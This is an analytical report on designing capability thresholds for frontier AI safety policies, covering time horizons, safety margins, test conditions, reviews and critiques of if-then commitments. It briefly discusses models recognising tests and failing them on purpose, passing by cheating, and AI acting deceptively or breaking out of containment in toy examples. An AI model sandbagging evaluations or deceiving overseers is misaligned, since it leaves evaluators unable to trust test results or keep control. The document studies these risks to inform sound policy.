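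Another option is to measure how much a model speeds people up, which doesn't require a task that is too hard for the model. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. The Fable 5 group reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8x speed-up. But the pilot covered only one task, and each new model requires another experiment with human participants.

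A duty still has to begin somewhere on the scale, and no time horizon is dangerous in itself. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam had to reconstruct the METR values from another index, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, so the true gap could be smaller. But a factor of 33 is about five doublings, so a duty set at the same number of hours on both measures could start about 20 months later on the company data than on the METR-style estimates.

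### How far below the danger point?

Suppose an ability doubles every d months and a company tests for it every T months. In the worst case, a model scores just under the line and nobody tests again for T months, during which the ability grows by a factor of 2^(T/d). To keep it below the danger point until the next test, the company has to set the line at:

line = danger point / 2^(T/d)

The table gives the factor by which the line must sit below the danger point.

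| Months between tests | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 12 | 3.3 | 8 | 16 |

Suppose the danger point were a time horizon of 80 hours (an invented figure). With tests every six months, the threshold would be 28 hours if time horizons doubled every four months, and 20 hours if they doubled every three. Setting it this low has a smaller drawback than it may seem, because the test that detects the ability comes at most six months before the danger point, and three months before it on average.

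T must also include the time it takes to build safeguards. If that takes three months and the doubling time is four months, the factor rises from 2.8 to 4.8 and the line falls to 17 hours.

Measurement error lowers the threshold again. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that different ways of handling the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Allowing for that error lowers the threshold to about seven hours, which Claude Opus 4.6 passed in February 2026. If the measured horizons were right, the safeguards start nearly five months earlier than necessary. The correction is unnecessary if the danger point comes from the same tasks, because the error then affects the danger point and the measured horizons equally.

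An error in the growth rate can make the margin too small. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, reported a doubling time of about seven months. A company that relied on that estimate would have chosen a factor of 1.8 for six-monthly tests. At the faster pace since 2023, the ability would have passed the danger point less than four months after a test, leaving more than two months without safeguards. If growth is instead slower than expected, as it may be if *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) is right to question the exponential trend, the main practical consequence is that the safeguards are introduced early.

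A sudden jump causes the same problem even if the average rate is correct. Claude Opus 4.6 came two and a half months after Opus 4.5. A four-month doubling time would predict growth by a factor of 1.5 over that period, but the measured horizon grew by a factor of 2.4. With a margin of 1.5, a model could have gone from just under the threshold to about 1.6 times the danger point in one release.

Testing every new model before anyone uses it protects against jumps in capability better than relying on a calendar. The margin then need only cover what the model gains afterwards from better tools and prompting. But the company's own researchers may use a model before its tests are finished. A margin for jumps could be based on the spread of past jumps, much as the schedule-risk curves for NASA spacecraft used past overruns.

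### The conditions belong in the threshold

A test result holds only under the conditions of the test, just as a Level 4 car is Level 4 only within its operational design domain. A model that seems to lack an ability may show it when given a different prompt or further training. A threshold should therefore state at least four conditions.

| Condition | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
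| Tools | Whether the model can search the web, run code or control equipment | A model may fail alone and succeed with tools |
| Access | Whether people use it through the company or can download it | Anyone who has the model's weights can undo its training to refuse requests |
| Users | Their skill, time and money | Help that is useless to a novice may be enough for a biologist |
| Safeguards | Whether filters are on or off during the test | With filters on, the test measures the filters as well as the model |

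Karnofsky gives an example of a threshold that specifies the user: a malicious person with a college education but no deep expertise, and with perhaps $50,000 and six months. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

This approach requires more testing. Even two options for each of the four conditions produce 16 combinations. A METR time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, so running all 16 in sequence would take four to more than seven months, by which time the company may have released another model. Testers can save time by trying only the most dangerous permitted combination, but that will produce more false alarms.

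Conditions are also harder to enforce for AI than for cars. A robotaxi company can keep its cars within a set area. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw a tool or close an account, but nobody can impose new conditions on a model that people have already downloaded.

### Safeguards until someone rules the ability out

A rule can require safeguards once someone has shown that a model has an ability, or until someone has ruled the ability out. The second kind of rule makes sense when models improve faster than tests, and it is why Anthropic applied its biological safeguards in May 2025.

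Ruling an ability out has since become harder. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model's results fitted the existing trend. For Mythos 5.1, in September, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. In its November summary for Mythos 5.2, METR called full automation of AI research unlikely but expressed uncertainty.

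Company policies rarely give a number that would settle whether "unlikely" counts as ruled out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, since words such as "severe" and "acceptable" often had no measurable meaning. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* objects that the frameworks almost never state how much risk remains after the safeguards. Karnofsky concedes that it will probably never be possible to rule an ability out completely. Without a stated probability, a strict rule would therefore keep the safeguards on every capable model forever, whatever the tests showed.

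Thresholds can also cause false alarms. Suppose (the figures are invented) that five models in 100 have a dangerous ability, and that a test flags 95 percent of the dangerous models and 20 percent of the harmless ones. It will flag about five dangerous models and 19 harmless ones, so four alarms in five are false. That may be tolerable if the safeguard is a filter that occasionally blocks a legitimate biologist. If it is a six-month pause, most pauses will be unnecessary, and companies will probably look for a way out of the rule. It seems best to apply the less disruptive safeguards until someone rules the ability out, and to require stronger evidence for the more disruptive ones, though those may then come too late.

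A model that recognises a test could also fail it deliberately. Even 300 failures in a row would then be weak evidence that it lacks the ability, because deliberate failures look the same as real ones. Testers can train the model on similar tasks to see whether the ability appears, or read its reasoning, as Anthropic let METR do for Mythos 5.1. Neither method is certain to expose deliberate failure. Models also sometimes pass without having the ability, by cheating or by remembering a published answer.

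### Reviews and evidence from outside the tests

How people use a model in ordinary work is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on a test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports how six leading models did on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for an employee, although two were at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities. A threshold based only on benchmarks would miss that difference. But evidence from real use usually arrives after release, so it is better for correcting a threshold than for triggering one in time.

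Most of this evidence belongs to the companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions affected them, but readers can't check METR's reasons for those conclusions. Naam wants companies to compete to publish such data and considers OpenAI well ahead of Anthropic.

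A fixed review date makes somebody check whether a threshold still measures the right thing, even if no test has triggered it. Reviewers can also look for dangers that nobody had listed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored most companies close to zero for committing to identify unknown risks.

A company could use the review to loosen the rule. The same assessment found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific, and noted that outsiders can't easily tell such revisions from sensible adaptation unless the company publishes each change and the reason for it. A waiting period would help too. If looser requirements had taken effect only after six months, Anthropic could not have narrowed its security standard about a week before the standard applied.

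### What companies have tried

Twelve of the twenty companies that agreed to publish policies on dangerous capabilities had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The last column below lists ideas that, as far as public documents show, nobody has put into practice for AI.

| Design | In use | Only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous measurement | METR's time horizons, and a pilot on speed-up | A duty that begins at a stated time horizon |
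| Margin | Buffers whose size depends on the company's judgement | A buffer calculated from the growth rate and the time between tests |
| Stated conditions | Thresholds that describe the user, and tests with filters off | Approval that lapses when the tools or users change |
| Reversed burden of proof | Anthropic's biological safeguards | A stated probability at which an ability counts as ruled out |
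| Reviews and outside evidence | METR's assessment inside Anthropic | A waiting period before a company can loosen a threshold |

### Critics of if-then commitments

Some critics doubt that anyone will act when the condition in an if-then commitment is met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a commitment that a cautious person might have written in 2020, to pause if AI behaves deceptively, breaks out of containment in a toy example or starts to act as an agent. AI has since done all of these, and development continued. The essay proposes that developers now honour the commitments they would have made then. Otherwise people get used to each new ability as it arrives and keep moving the threshold.

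This is a good warning about moving thresholds, but the imagined commitments are weak evidence that companies should have stopped. Nobody had made them, and their conditions were chosen with knowledge of which ones had come true. The early examples also caused no catastrophe, so those thresholds may have been too sensitive. A better test is a commitment that a company published in advance, such as Anthropic's promise to pause, which it withdrew in February 2026.

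Competition is the more serious problem. In 2024 Karnofsky suggested that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause that releases a company if a rival without such commitments is close to building a more capable model. The clause keeps a careful company from falling behind a careless one, but it also makes the safeguards depend on the least careful competitor.

GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* argues that such reasoning can lower standards suddenly, when one company lowers its own and frees several others to do the same, or gradually, through many small increases in risk. It can also be wrong about the total danger. A second unguarded model adds little to the risk from a terrorist who already has the first, but accidents such as bad medical advice increase with the number of users. Karnofsky didn't expect voluntary commitments to stop companies racing for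 large profits, and thought the approach would eventually need regulation and probably international coordination.
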